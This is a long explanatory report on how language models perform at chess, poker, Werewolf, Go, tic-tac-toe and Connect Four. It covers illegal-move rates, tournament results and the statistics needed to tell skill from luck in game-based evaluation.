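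Depending on the model, between 57% and 97% of the illegal moves on random placements came in positions with a check. Unfamiliarity also had an effect in positions without a check, where GPT-4o's rate of illegal moves rose from 32.7% after random play to 51.7% on random placements. But almost all of the illegal moves GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made on random placements were in positions with a check. It made illegal moves on 21.9% of those positions, compared with 0.9% of the ones without a check.

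Pleiss and colleagues infer that reasoning in its current form mainly amplifies memorised knowledge. GPT-5 wrote about five times as much for a random placement as for an opening, yet reasoning reduced its average loss, counting illegal moves, by 65% on random placements and 77% on openings. The paper's results for the middle set are hard to reconcile with this inference. Those positions are not in the database either, but reasoning reduced the loss on them by 85% and eliminated illegal moves.

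Two newer models, run at their lowest reasoning settings, showed the same decline. Google's Gemini 3 Flash went from 0.2% illegal moves in the openings to 51.6% on random placements, and Claude Opus 4.6 went from 2.2% to 72.0%. Claude's 72.0% is partly due to replies that didn't follow the required format. On 200 of the 500 random placements, it started reasoning in prose instead of giving its answer and hit the researchers' length limit. Without those replies, its rate was 54.3%, though the excluded positions may also have been harder.

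### Rotating, mirroring and recolouring the board

Another way to make a position unfamiliar is to change how it looks without changing its value. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked six models to evaluate positions in centipawns before and after such changes, using 500 pairs of positions for each change. Reflecting the board from left to right should leave the evaluation the same if castling is no longer possible. Exchanging the two sides should only reverse its sign. Turning the board by 180 degrees would normally change the evaluation because pawns move in one direction, so the researchers removed the pawns for that test. They also rewrote FEN lines as plain descriptions, and in a fifth test they compared positions one move apart.

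The first version of the study reported an "Accuracy-Stability Paradox". GPT-5.1 was one of the most accurate models on ordinary positions, but its evaluations changed by an average of more than 2,500 centipawns when the board was rotated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Turbo seemed much more stable. The current version keeps these averages but no longer concludes from them that there is a paradox. Each average covers only the pairs of original and rotated positions for which the model gave both an ordinary score, so it leaves out pairs where the model refused to answer or claimed a forced mate. The last column of the table shows how few pairs were left for most models.

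| Model | Average error against Stockfish | Average gap, four tests without rotation | Average gap, rotation | Rotated pairs in that average (of 500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 330 | 194 | 627 | 48 |
| GPT-5.1 | 362 | 186 | 2531 | 366 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 394 | 207 | 726 | 87 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 443 | 253 | 997 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 595 | 586 | 855 | 50 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 736 | 637 | 1047 | 104 |

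GPT-5.1 usually gave ordinary scores that disagreed, so its failures counted toward its average. In 274 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 claimed a forced mate in at least one position, although Stockfish found none, and those failures were left out of its average. Song and colleagues found that across all 500 pairs, no model gave evaluations within 300 centipawns (about the value of a knight) of each other more than 10.6% of the time. All six models therefore fail on rotation, and the paradox disappears, since on the other tests the more accurate models are also the more stable ones, except that the top two change places.

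The models declined to evaluate 1,367 of the 3,000 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the same positions before rotation. In most of these refusals they called the position illegal, and in 818 they wrongly claimed that one side had more than one king. These models were misreading the FEN line before they could judge the position. A FEN line normally begins with the rows where Black's pieces start, but after rotation the white king was usually in one of the first two rows. Song and colleagues suggest that the models rely on how such lines usually look. Some of the illegal moves on randomly placed boards could have the same cause.

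The models also accepted impossible positions. Of 500 such positions, some with two white kings or no black king, DeepSeek Chat evaluated 279 as if nothing was wrong, while Gemini 2.5 Flash evaluated only 20.

The milder changes, which were mirroring the board, exchanging the sides and changing the format, caused problems too. Among pairs with two ordinary scores, the scores differed by more than 300 centipawns in 13% to 41% of cases, depending on the model. Some of this may be run-to-run variance, because the researchers asked for each evaluation only once. Five of the six models answered without a thinking stage, so the results provide little evidence about models that reason before they reply.

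### Strange positions are hard for people too

Strong chess players rely heavily on recognising familiar groups of pieces, and a random board contains few of them, so people would probably also choose worse moves there. Pleiss and colleagues accept this objection about move quality, since they tested no people on their positions.

They do not accept it for illegal moves. The rules are the same on every board, so a person who knows them should be slower on a strange one but not break them more often. In support, they cite a 2023 experiment in which experts and novices had to spot double checks, where two pieces attack the king at once. Replacing the usual piece symbols with letters slowed both groups, but their error rates stayed below 1%. Spotting double checks is a much narrower task than finding a legal move on a random board, so the experiment supports the argument only weakly.

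The argument also overlooks that a careless player will break the rules much more often when in check, because most moves that would otherwise be legal are then forbidden. A player who doesn't look for checks may still make legal moves in an opening, but not on these boards. Even so, a person who knows the rules and has enough time should find a legal move nearly every time. The models with little or no reasoning fell far short of that, and GPT-5 with moderate reasoning came much closer. The task is also easier than learning a game from scratch, as ARC-AGI-3 requires.

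Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) offers a small human comparison for choosing good moves in new positions. It uses 100 generated positions that appear in no other source. A program plays six random moves for each side, then has Stockfish continue the game at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish at full strength then searches the game for positions with a single best move that the weaker version missed. The program discards puzzles whose answer is an obvious capture. The model receives each position as a line of FEN notation and must name the single best move.

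When Epoch AI published the puzzles in December 2025, every leading model solved fewer than 40% of them. By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 64.0%, the highest of 55 results, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). In October, Epoch released a second version, partly because some Claude models had often reached their text limit before submitting a move. Epoch describes the new scores as broadly similar.

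Epoch also gave five experienced players 20 puzzles each. The best two, rated 2400 and 2035, each solved 75%, and the other three solved 40% to 50%. Together, the five solved 57 of the 99 puzzles that counted, or 58%. Their puzzles were slightly harder than the full set, and models scored about five percentage points lower on them on average. GPT-5.6 Sol therefore seems roughly level with these players and perhaps a little behind the best of them, though 20 puzzles are too few to measure any one player's ability precisely.

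GPT-5.6 Sol could not have solved most of these puzzles by recalling master games, since the positions come from random openings and engine play. It could have seen the puzzles themselves, because Epoch had put earlier models' solutions online. If it had not seen them, its score is good evidence that a general-purpose model can apply what it learned about chess to new positions, at least when they resemble positions from ordinary games.

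### Queen, with and without its chess network

Princeton's Queen shows how differently a language model plays when a chess engine supplies the knowledge. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, 2026) built Queen by connecting a small language model with little or no chess training to a network from the engine Leela Chess Zero. The network processes the position, and extra layers pass its internal activity to the language model while the model writes. The researchers trained these layers first on questions about the current board, such as which pieces could give check, and then on questions about the board up to eight moves later.

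Queen then went through seven rounds of further training. In each round, it analysed the positions after its three most promising moves, and a second language model merged the analyses into an explanation of the original position. Queen then learned from the merged explanations that held up when checked against Stockfish. Its rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median Lichess grandmaster's 2730. The chess network alone has a rating of 2987, according to Novaknown.

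The often-quoted drop from 2697 to 514 compares models from two different stages of training. Bhaskar and colleagues replaced the network with a written list of the pieces before the seven rounds, when the complete model was rated 1782. Without the network, the language model lost all 32 of its games. Another chess model that lost every game also received 514, so that rating is a floor set by the choice of opponents, not a measure of strength. Keeping the network but skipping the questions about the board also gave 514, which suggests that the language model couldn't use the engine's knowledge until it had learned to read it.

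Large general-purpose models score far above 514 without any such network. In the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 2071 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201, though Sol is more than 400 points lower on the Lichess-based leaderboard.

Queen's lead is smaller when a model has to predict a whole line of play. Bhaskar and colleagues asked models to predict both sides' moves in 1,000 Lichess puzzles, without showing them the board again after each move. Queen avoided serious mistakes on the first move in 91.6% of the puzzles, compared with 81.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. For the whole line, the figures were 68.8% and 65.1%. Queen's chess network reads only the starting position, so its language model has to track every later change by itself.

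## Google's Game Arena: chess, poker and Werewolf tournaments

Most of the tests so far compared a model with an engine, a random player or a known best move. In Game Arena, language models play one another, so a win may come from one model's skill or from the other's mistakes. Google DeepMind runs the platform with Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data science competitions. They opened it with a three-day chess exhibition in August 2025 and added poker and the party game Werewolf in February 2026.

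### The chess exhibition of August 2025

Chess.com's preview, *Which AI Model Is The Best At Chess?* (2025), describes a knockout tournament among eight models, seeded by preliminary test matches. Each match had up to four games. The first model to reach 2.5 points advanced, according to Take Take Take's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Tournament*, but the models went on playing after a match was decided. Pinhata's *Grok 4 Dominates AI Chess Tournament Day 1* (2025) reports that a model had four attempts to find a legal move and lost the game if all four failed.

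| Date | Round | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August | Quarter-final | o3 4–0 Kimi K2 |
| 5 August | Quarter-final | o4-mini 4–0 DeepSeek R1 |
| 5 August | Quarter-final | Gemini 2.5 Pro 4–0 Claude 4 Opus |
| 5 August | Quarter-final | Grok 4 4–0 Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 6 August | Semi-final | o3 4–0 o4-mini |
| 6 August | Semi-final | Grok 4 3–2 Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| 7 August | Third place | Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.5–0.5 o4-mini |
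| 7 August | Final | o3 4–0 Grok 4 |

Kimi K2 forfeited all four of its games, each within eight moves. It followed known openings without trouble but failed soon after leaving them. Pinhata found from its written comments that it sometimes knew where the pieces were but got their moves wrong, and that in the second game it was wrong about where several pieces were. Kimi K2 had just played a normal opening, so its four illegal attempts in a row probably came from a single misunderstanding of the position, which further attempts did not correct.

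The match between o4-mini and DeepSeek R1 also began with good opening moves and then turned into a series of blunders, though o4-mini delivered checkmate twice. Claude 4 Opus kept its first game against Gemini 2.5 Pro even until move ten, when it pushed a pawn to g5, losing the pawn and weakening its king's defenses. In the fourth game, Gemini was ahead by 32 points of material, more than the value of three queens, but still left pieces where Claude could take them before it gave checkmate.

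Pinhata thought Grok 4 played the best chess of the day, because it seemed to look deliberately for undefended pieces and take them. He concluded that Grok did not share the other models' trouble with seeing the whole board, understanding how pieces interact and making legal moves. Four games against Gemini 2.5 Flash weren't enough to establish that. Flash gave away several pieces, and at most two of Grok's wins can have been checkmates, since Pinhata says only the match between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude had more checkmates than forfeits.

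The next day, Grok was level with Gemini 2.5 Pro after four games and went through by winning an Armageddon game, according to Chessdom's *Grok vs o3 Open AI is the final of Kaggle Arena*. Armageddon is a tie-break in which a draw counts as a win for Black. Sportsermon's *Kaggle Game Arena AI Chess Exhibition Tournament Semifinals Recap* says Grok blundered early in the match and Gemini lost its queen in the deciding endgame. That account mislabels the other semi-final, so its details are uncertain, but the level score alone shows that Grok struggled before it met o3.

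### How both finalists lost their queens

Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, commented on the final with grandmaster David Howell. In the first game, Grok soon gave up a bishop and then kept exchanging pieces, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI o3 checkmates Grok in a chess showdown*. Exchanges usually help the side that is ahead, because its extra piece matters more on an emptier board. In the second game, Grok lost its queen. In Firstpost's *Magnus Carlsen grills Elon Musk Grok 4*, Carlsen expresses dismay at "the combination of knight g4 and queen a2" and compares Grok to a club player who knows only opening theory.

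In the fourth game, o3 made the first big mistake. Luke McShane's *LLM chess* (2025), a column in The Spectator, gives the first 22 moves. Both models followed a well-known line of the Sicilian Defence for ten moves. On move 11, o3, playing White, advanced a pawn from e4 to e5, which opened the diagonal leading to its own queen on f3. Grok moved a bishop to b7, attacking the queen, with a rook behind the queen on the same diagonal. o3 needed to move its queen but moved a bishop to g2 instead. This protected the queen, but Grok could still take it and lose only a bishop in return, which it did.

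Grok was now six points of material ahead. On move 16, o3 took a pawn on d6 with its own pawn, attacking both Grok's king on e7 and its queen on c7. Grok took this pawn with its queen. o3 then moved its knight from d4 to f5, checking the king and attacking the queen, and Grok lost its queen for the knight. Grok could have avoided this fork by taking the pawn with its king. Material was level after move 18, and after move 22 each side had one rook and o3 was a pawn ahead. Grok resigned on move 54.

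Each of these blunders overlooked a simple reply. They were legal moves, so neither a list of legal moves nor extra attempts would have prevented them. They also make the difference between the finalists look smaller than the score does. Grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura said during his livestream that Grok had made many mistakes and OpenAI had not, as the BBC's *OpenAI beats Elon Musk's Grok in AI chess tournament* reported. But in the fourth game, o3 made a mistake as bad as Grok's and won because Grok then made another.

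### Did Grok 4 collapse?

In a later report, which the BBC quotes, Pinhata wrote that Grok had seemed by far the strongest player until "the illusion fell through on the last day". He called its play in the final "unrecognizable".

Grok lost the first game of the final, so the results do not show a collapse within that match. At most, they could show a decline from one day to the next. It is hard to see what would cause one, since language models don't tire and Game Arena's published harness builds its prompts from the state of the current game. Grok's opponents, however, became stronger. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave pieces away, Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten Claude 4–0, and o3 won all 12 of its games in the tournament. A mediocre player who meets opponents in that order may win easily, then narrowly, then lose badly, without any change in its own play.

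The final was also short, at only four games. If a player has a probability q of winning each game and there are no draws, its chance of winning all four is q⁴. Two equal players each have a 1 in 16 chance of a sweep, so one of them will sweep one time in eight. A player who wins 70% of games sweeps 24% of the time, and one who wins 90% sweeps 66% of the time.

Luck alone is unlikely to explain the results of the whole tournament. If all eight models had been equally good, the chance of four sweeps in four quarter-finals would have been one in 4,096. The models differed greatly, including in their ability to make legal moves at all. But a single 4–0 result is weak evidence of how large the difference was between two particular models.

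Other games between the same models provide a better estimate. Chessdom's *AI models chess rating list published* (2025) rates o3 at 1686 and Grok 4 at 1395, based mostly on games that Kaggle ran off camera. That 291-point gap gives o3 an expected score of 84%, so without draws it would sweep a four-game match about half the time. Carlsen guessed much lower ratings, about 1200 for o3 and 800 for Grok, according to MoneyOval's *How did o3 blank Grok 4-0 in AI chess?*. His 400-point gap would put the chance of a sweep at 68%. Either gap is enough to explain o3's 4-0 win in the final.

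These calculations assume that the exhibition games were typical. Google said it had "selected a sample" of matches for the event but did not say how. The ratings also cannot show whether Grok's play tended to get much worse partway through its games.

### What evidence from the games could settle it

The moves of a match contain far more information than its score. MoneyOval says the four games of the final lasted 35, 30, 28 and 54 moves, so Grok would have made 147 decisions. Researchers could use Stockfish's evaluations to compare how often Grok blundered in the final and on the first day.

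Suppose Grok had made 6 blunders in 120 moves on the first day (5%) and 18 in 147 moves in the final (12%). These numbers are invented to show the method. The standard error, which measures how much a result typically varies by chance, is for the difference between two rates

SE = √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p is the overall blunder rate and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of moves. Here p is 9%, and the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. The difference of 7.2 points is about two standard errors, which would happen by chance roughly one time in 25. So even if Grok's blunder rate had more than doubled, the evidence of a decline would be only moderate. It would be weaker still if blunders came in clusters, since the moves would then not be independent.

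A higher blunder rate in the final might also reflect harder positions. To test this, researchers could give Grok positions from the final and from its first-day games many times each, in random order and under the same conditions. If it blundered more in the final's positions, their difficulty would explain at least part of the higher rate. If it handled them well, the final was probably an unlucky run, or conditions that day were different.

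Detecting a collapse within games instead requires comparing the quality of play by move number. The exhibition suggests such a collapse, because Kimi K2, DeepSeek R1 and Grok all played sensible openings and then blundered. McShane notes that almost every game began with the Sicilian Defence and assumes the models absorbed it from human writing. Positions also become harder after the opening, so the right test is whether the models get worse faster than a human-like engine of similar strength, such as Maia, playing from the same positions.

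MoneyOval reports that o3 averaged 90.8% accuracy in the final and Grok 80.2%, but doesn't say where these figures come from. Even if the figures are right, averages over the final don't show when the errors occurred or how Grok had played two days earlier. MoneyOval also says that all four games ended in checkmate, which contradicts McShane's account of the fourth.

### The all-play-all leaderboard

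Google planned to rank the models through an all-play-all system, with more than a hundred matches between every pair, rather than by the exhibition. Afterwards the organisers, quoted by Chessdom, gave the number as "40+ matches per pairing". They also said the models had used only text, without tools or a check on their moves.

If each of these matches was a single game, even the smaller number gives a much more precise estimate of a player's score than a four-game final. The table shows the margin of error (1.96 standard errors) for a player's score against an equal opponent, ignoring draws.

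| Games | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 points | ±49 points |
| 40 | 7.9 points | ±15 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±10 points |

For a pair such as o3 and Grok, a score of 84% over 40 games would put the rating gap between about 170 and 530 points, and 100 games would narrow the range to about 210 to 410. The leaderboard estimates the gap more precisely because each rating also draws on games against the other models.

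A rating treats every loss alike, however many games are played. When Kimi K2 forfeited four games, o3 gained four wins without having to show much skill. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* proposes to measure reliability and proficiency separately. It first estimates how likely a game is to end early, through a timeout or repeated invalid moves, and then estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss in games that end properly. The researchers fitted this statistical model to about 38,000 matches in 30 games, played by 57 AI models and some human players. A company choosing an AI model for real work would want both measures, since a model that often forfeits needs different safeguards from one that finishes every game but plays badly.

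Kelly reported that by February 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest chess ratings in Game Arena, well above the Gemini 2.5 models, and that their written reasoning referred to pawn structure, king safety and piece mobility. That is weak evidence of planning, because a model can use the right concepts and still overlook an attack on its queen. Google models are also near the top of the Lichess-based leaderboard described earlier.

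### Poker, and the number of hands it takes

In chess, both players see the whole board. In Texas Hold'em poker, each player holds two private cards and shares five others, which the dealer reveals in stages between rounds of betting. Game Arena uses the two-player, no-limit form, in which a player may bet all of their chips at any time. To do well, a model has to estimate what the opponent holds and adapt to the opponent's style, and adapting requires some record of earlier hands. Without that record, a poker session is a series of short, separate problems, so it tests consistency over a long horizon only if the harness preserves the record.

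Kelly announced that the top eight models on the poker leaderboard would play a knockout starting on 2 February 2026, with the final and the full ranking to follow on 4 February, so the announcement names no winner. The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games* says that Gemini 3 Pro and Flash led all the rankings, but Kelly mentions their lead only in chess and Werewolf. Big Al (2026) posted an interview with a DeepMind employee in *Gaming tournament going on between AI versions*, and the interview's title gives the number of poker hands as 900,000.

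That number is less extravagant than it sounds. Poker players measure results in big blinds, the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and usually give the average win per 100 hands. If the result of one hand has a standard deviation of σ big blinds, the standard error of this average after N hands is

SE = 100σ / √N.

Suppose that σ is 15, a plausible value for two-player no-limit poker, and that one player has a true advantage of 10 big blinds per 100 hands, which is large.

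| Hands | Standard error (big blinds per 100 hands) | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47 | ±93 |
| 20,000 | 10.6 | ±21 |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | ±9 |
| 900,000 | 1.6 | ±3 |

After 1,000 hands, luck hides the better player's advantage. The margin of error shrinks to 10 big blinds only after about 86,000 hands, and even then, a true advantage of that size would measure above the margin only half the time. If Game Arena divided its 900,000 hands equally among the pairings of ten models, each pairing would play 20,000, too few to separate two closely matched models directly. But each model would play 180,000 hands in all, enough to measure its average result against the field to within about 7 big blinds.

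In a smaller contest in 2025, nine models played 3,799 hands on PokerBattle.ai with a big blind of $20. OpenAI's o3 finished first with a profit of $36,691, according to tbreak's *OpenAI o3 wins AI poker tournament*. That is an enormous win rate, about 48 big blinds per 100 hands, but luck could explain much of it. If the standard deviation is 15 big blinds per hand, the standard error is 24 big blinds per 100 hands, and the luckiest of nine equal players would on average finish about one and a half standard errors ahead, at a rate of about 36. If the standard deviation is 20, which is possible because the models started with 5,000 big blinds each, the luckiest player would be expected to roughly match o3's rate. TechRadar's *OpenAI beats Google, Meta, and Grok in all-AI poker tournament* attributes the victory to o3 playing the most consistent game, but the profit alone does not support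 that.

In Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played more hands, 20,000 in all, at tables of ten. GPT-5.2 had the highest rating, 1131.8. If the models shared the seats equally, each played about 11,800 hands, so small differences in these ratings may also be luck. The test bears directly on long horizons because the text a model must take in can grow past 100,000 tokens (fragments of words) as play goes on.

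Researchers can also remove some of the luck instead of playing more hands. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tests language models against a superhuman poker program and corrects the results with a method called AIVAT. Whenever the dealer turns up a card, AIVAT compares the estimated value of the player's position after that card with the average over all the cards that could have come, and subtracts the difference from the result. This lowers the player's result after a good card and raises it after a bad one. The differences average out to zero, so the correction does not favour either side. Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT needs only a tenth as many hands for the same precision, which would reduce the 86,000 hands in the example above to about 8,600.

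### Werewolf and its equilibrium rating

Werewolf is a conversation game in which a minority of players are secretly werewolves. The werewolves know one another, while the villagers do not know anyone else's role. *Werewolf Arena* (2024), an earlier test for language models, has eight players: two werewolves, four ordinary villagers, a doctor and a seer. At night the werewolves choose a victim, the doctor tries to protect someone, and the seer learns one player's role. By day all the players talk and then vote to expel one of them. The villagers win if they expel every werewolf.

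Kaggle's *Evaluating LLMs by finding werewolves* (2026) presents Werewolf as a test of communication, teamwork and deduction from incomplete information. Unlike chess, the game also requires players to keep track of what others have said, some of which is false. Kelly, a product manager at Google DeepMind, reports that Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, which held the top two places on 22 January 2026, could identify players whose votes did not match their public claims. Kelly gives no error rates, so the report shows that the models can do this but not how regularly they do.

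A win belongs to the whole team, so a model's contribution is hard to isolate. Suppose having a good model in one villager's seat raises the team's chance of winning from 50% to 55%. The 95% margin of error on the win rate would shrink to five percentage points only after about 384 games. If the good model always played with strong teammates, its win rate would still partly reflect their play even after that many games, so the organisers have to vary the teams and roles.

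The Werewolf leaderboard lists an "Equilibrium Rating" instead of Elo. Kelly's announcement does not give the formula, but *Reevaluating Openended Evaluation of Large Language Models* discusses ratings of this general type and questions whether rising Elo scores reflect progress across a range of skills. One weakness of ratings based on average results is that they depend on which opponents are in the pool. If model A always beats B, B always beats C, and C always beats A, then every model scores 50% in a pool with one copy of each. Adding nine more copies of C raises B's score to 91% and lowers A's to 9%, although no model has changed.

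In its simplest form, an equilibrium rating avoids this by measuring each model against a balanced mixture of opponents, chosen so that no model can average more than 50% against it. In the example, the mixture gives a third of the weight to A, a third to B and a third to all the copies of C together, and every model scores 50%, as before. This is useful in a game like Werewolf, where a model may be good at deceiving some opponents and not others. But the rating still depends on the observed results, so it needs as many games as any other method to tell skill from luck.

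## Go and smaller board games

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the empty intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and each tries to control more territory. Stones never move, but they can be captured. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* (Chen, Deng and Paullada, 2026) defines the terms used to describe capture. Stones of one colour that connect along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent removes the whole group by filling the last one. An atari is a move that leaves a group with a single liberty, threatening capture on the next turn.

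### What Go asks of a text model

A common measure of a game's complexity is b^d, where b is the average number of legal moves and d is the usual length of a game. *Mixing Expert Knowledge* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) puts b at about 250 and d at about 150 for Go, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. That makes about 10^360 possible games of Go and 10^123 of chess. Many games of Go last more than 200 moves.

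Keeping track of the board is also harder in Go than in chess. In chess, a captured piece is nearly always on the square named in the move. A Go record lists only the points where the players put stones, so a reader has to count liberties to work out which stones were captured, sometimes for a group that stretches far from the last move.

In the position below, X marks Black's stones, O marks White's, and White is to move.

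```
6  .  .  .  .  .  .
5  .  .  X  X  .  .
4  .  X  O  O  .  .
3  .  .  X  X  .  .
2  .  .  .  .  .  .
   B  C  D  E  F  G
```

White's two stones have one liberty, F4. White can save them by playing there, which gives the larger group three liberties (F3, F5 and G4). Suppose that a language model playing White wrongly records the black stone on E3 as being on E2. It counts two liberties for the white group and finds no immediate danger, so it plays elsewhere. Black plays F4 and captures both stones. In the model's record they are still on the board, with one liberty at E3. If the model tries to save them by playing E3, the move is illegal because Black already has a stone there. The model will also count four liberties for the black stones on D5 and E5, which have six after the capture, and it may start an attack that cannot work.

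A ladder requires the same counting many times in a row. One player gives atari, the other escapes by adding a stone, the first gives atari again, and the chase zigzags across the board. If the fleeing group reaches the edge, it is captured. If it runs into a stone of its own color, it usually escapes, leaving the attacker with a string of weak stones. A single stone near the opposite corner can therefore decide whether the first atari was a good move. Programmers help even KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, by giving its neural network a map of the stones that a ladder can capture (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022, *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*).

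### General-purpose models at Go

The few published tests of general-purpose models playing full games of Go are small. In *LLM Go Tournament*, Zommers connected four models from 2024 and 2025 to a standard text protocol for Go programs. A model lost after three illegal moves. Illegal moves included unreadable coordinates, occupied points, suicide (filling one's own last liberty), and violations of the ko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier position. Ko makes a move's legality depend on the history of the game, as castling does in chess.

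GPT-4o lost all ten of its games to KataGo and all ten to Wally, a 400-line program from 1981 that runs in one kilobyte of memory. Zommers estimates that even the strongest of the four models was below 500 Elo, in the bottom 5% of players. He doesn't state the board size, but it was probably the full 19×19 board, because KataGo led GPT-4o by an average of 178 points and a 13×13 board has only 169.

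Illegal moves distorted the results between the models. OpenAI's o4-mini beat Grok 4 Fast 3–2 despite trailing by an average of about 61 points when the games stopped. In one of those games, Grok had the better position when it forfeited. GPT-4o beat DeepSeek R1 3–2 despite trailing by about 33 points. The match scores therefore reflect which model kept to the rules more than which played better Go.

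A newer model did slightly better in a pilot experiment on a 9×9 board. In Lunt's *LLMs suck at deep thinking part 3 trying to prove it fixed*, four OpenAI models, a random player and a group of human beginners all played one another once. A player forfeited only after more than 20 illegal attempts in a row. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each won two of their five games, the same as the random player. GPT-5 won four and lost to the humans, who won all five. With only one game per pairing, the results show little more than that GPT-5 was probably better than random.

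More recent models have been tested on Go problems instead of whole games. *TsuGO* (Bai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used 600 life-and-death problems, in which the player must find the move that saves or kills a group. Models had to give only the first move, either by choosing from four options or by finding it themselves. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Easy, four options | Easy, open | Hard, four options | Hard, open |
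|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.0 | – | – | 19.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.0 | 27.8 | 34.0 | 4.4 |

Guessing among four options would score 25%. The easy problems are for human players ranked between 15 and 11 kyu, well below average club strength, and their solutions are about three moves long. Gemini 3.1 Pro has a chess rating above 2000 on the Lichess-based leaderboard described earlier, so its chess ability does not carry over to Go at close to the same level.

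Bai and colleagues also turned each model's written reasoning into a tree of the moves it considered. Stronger models found the right first move sooner and stayed with it. Most models spread their effort much as a search program does when it has no neural network to suggest promising moves, and longer reasoning did not necessarily mean better search. The researchers had only summaries of some commercial models' reasoning, so those trees are less reliable.

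### Language models trained for Go

Specialised training greatly improves play. In an early attempt, *The Go Transformer* (Ciolino, Kalin and Noever, 2020) trained GPT-2 on records of champions' games and got sensible opening moves in the corners. Ma and colleagues went much further with LoGos, a Qwen model they trained on KataGo's analyses of 10 million positions and on worked solutions in mathematics and programming. They then rewarded it for choosing moves that KataGo rated highly.

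The test has 1,000 positions, and an answer counts as correct if it is one of KataGo's candidate moves (up to ten per position). LoGos scored 88.6%. A version of KataGo that imitates beginners scored 67.4%, and one that imitates top amateurs and professionals scored 87.8%. Among the general-purpose models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 34.3%, o1-mini 27.3% and DeepSeek R1 17.6%. With around 250 legal moves per position, random play would score about 4%, so these models showed some knowledge of Go, but much less than a beginner has.

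The prompt in this test listed the moves so far but did not show the board. LoGos became less accurate as the list grew, which Ma and colleagues call the "context curse". When they added the current board to the prompt as a grid of numbers and repeated the training, the new version stayed accurate in games of more than 200 moves. Much of the original decline therefore came from LoGos failing to keep track of the board.

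A model can choose good moves without reading the board accurately. Chen and colleagues trained the smaller version of LoGos further to name Go terms, then tested it on 1,000 pairs of positions that differed only in the placement of one stone. A certain move gave atari in the first position of each pair but not in the second, where the moved stone left the threatened group an extra liberty. The model judged both positions correctly in only 14.6% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing, because it gave the same answer to both positions 84% of the time, usually "atari". It recognised 69.8% of real ataris when the threatened group had two stones and 58.0% when it had five or more.

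These mistakes were associated with bad moves. In the second position of each pair, the supposed atari cut the player's chance of winning to about 5%, while a better move kept it near 49%. The model clearly preferred one of the two moves in only about a tenth of cases. In those cases, when it had wrongly labelled the worse move an atari, it preferred that move 91% of the time. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the wrong label caused the preference, and they studied only one model.

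### Tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and perfect opponents

Smaller games allow a stricter test because a program can play them perfectly. *SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) matched language models against perfect solvers at tic-tac-toe and Connect Four, and against Stockfish at chess. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a seven-column grid and try to line up four. The harness listed the legal moves and allowed ten retries.

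The best model, o1-preview, drew 90% of its tic-tac-toe games, and tic-tac-toe ends in a draw when both sides play perfectly. No model drew a game at Connect Four or chess. The table also gives the share of each model's moves that were among the engine's top three.

| Model | Draws at tic-tac-toe (%) | Top-three moves at Connect Four (%) | Top-three moves at chess (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70 | 83.1 | 45.9 |
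| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 78.9 | 49.5 |
| o1-mini | 50 | 87.0 | 36.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 78.9 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 84.1 | 32.2 |

The zeros at Connect Four are weaker evidence of poor play than they seem. The player who moves first can always win with perfect play, so a model that moves second against a perfect solver must lose. Yao and colleagues do not report who moved first. A model that moves first can still lose its winning position with a single mistake. If it picks a top-three move 83% of the time and its choices are independent, it will pick 15 in a row in only about 6% of games, and even a top-three move may be a losing one. Illegal moves explain little, since o1-preview, o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made almost none at Connect Four.

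All of these models are old. In Lunt's pilot, GPT-5 won all five of its games of four-in-a-row, including the one against the humans, but none of its opponents played perfectly. GPT-5 also did about as well at three games Lunt had invented as at the three familiar ones, which suggests it was not relying much on remembered strategy.

Small language models struggle with tic-tac-toe without training for it. In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) tested models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones. Before this training, the models found a best move in at most 8% of positions, even when the researchers forced their answers into the right format. Random legal play would do far better, so many of these answers were presumably illegal. After training, the models found a best move in 27% to 76% of positions. But the accuracy of the best model,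 which has 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 73% to 44% when the researchers drew the board in text characters instead of describing it in words. When they rotated or mirrored the board, it chose the matching move only about 57% of the time.

As in chess, preventing illegal moves does not by itself produce good play. In *LLM-Gomoku* (2025), a model played a game in which players try to line up five stones, and it often chose occupied points. Retries and a list of forbidden points helped early in the game, but as the board filled up, the model got stuck in endless loops and the program crashed. The developers solved this by having the harness collect legal points near the model's choice for the model to score.

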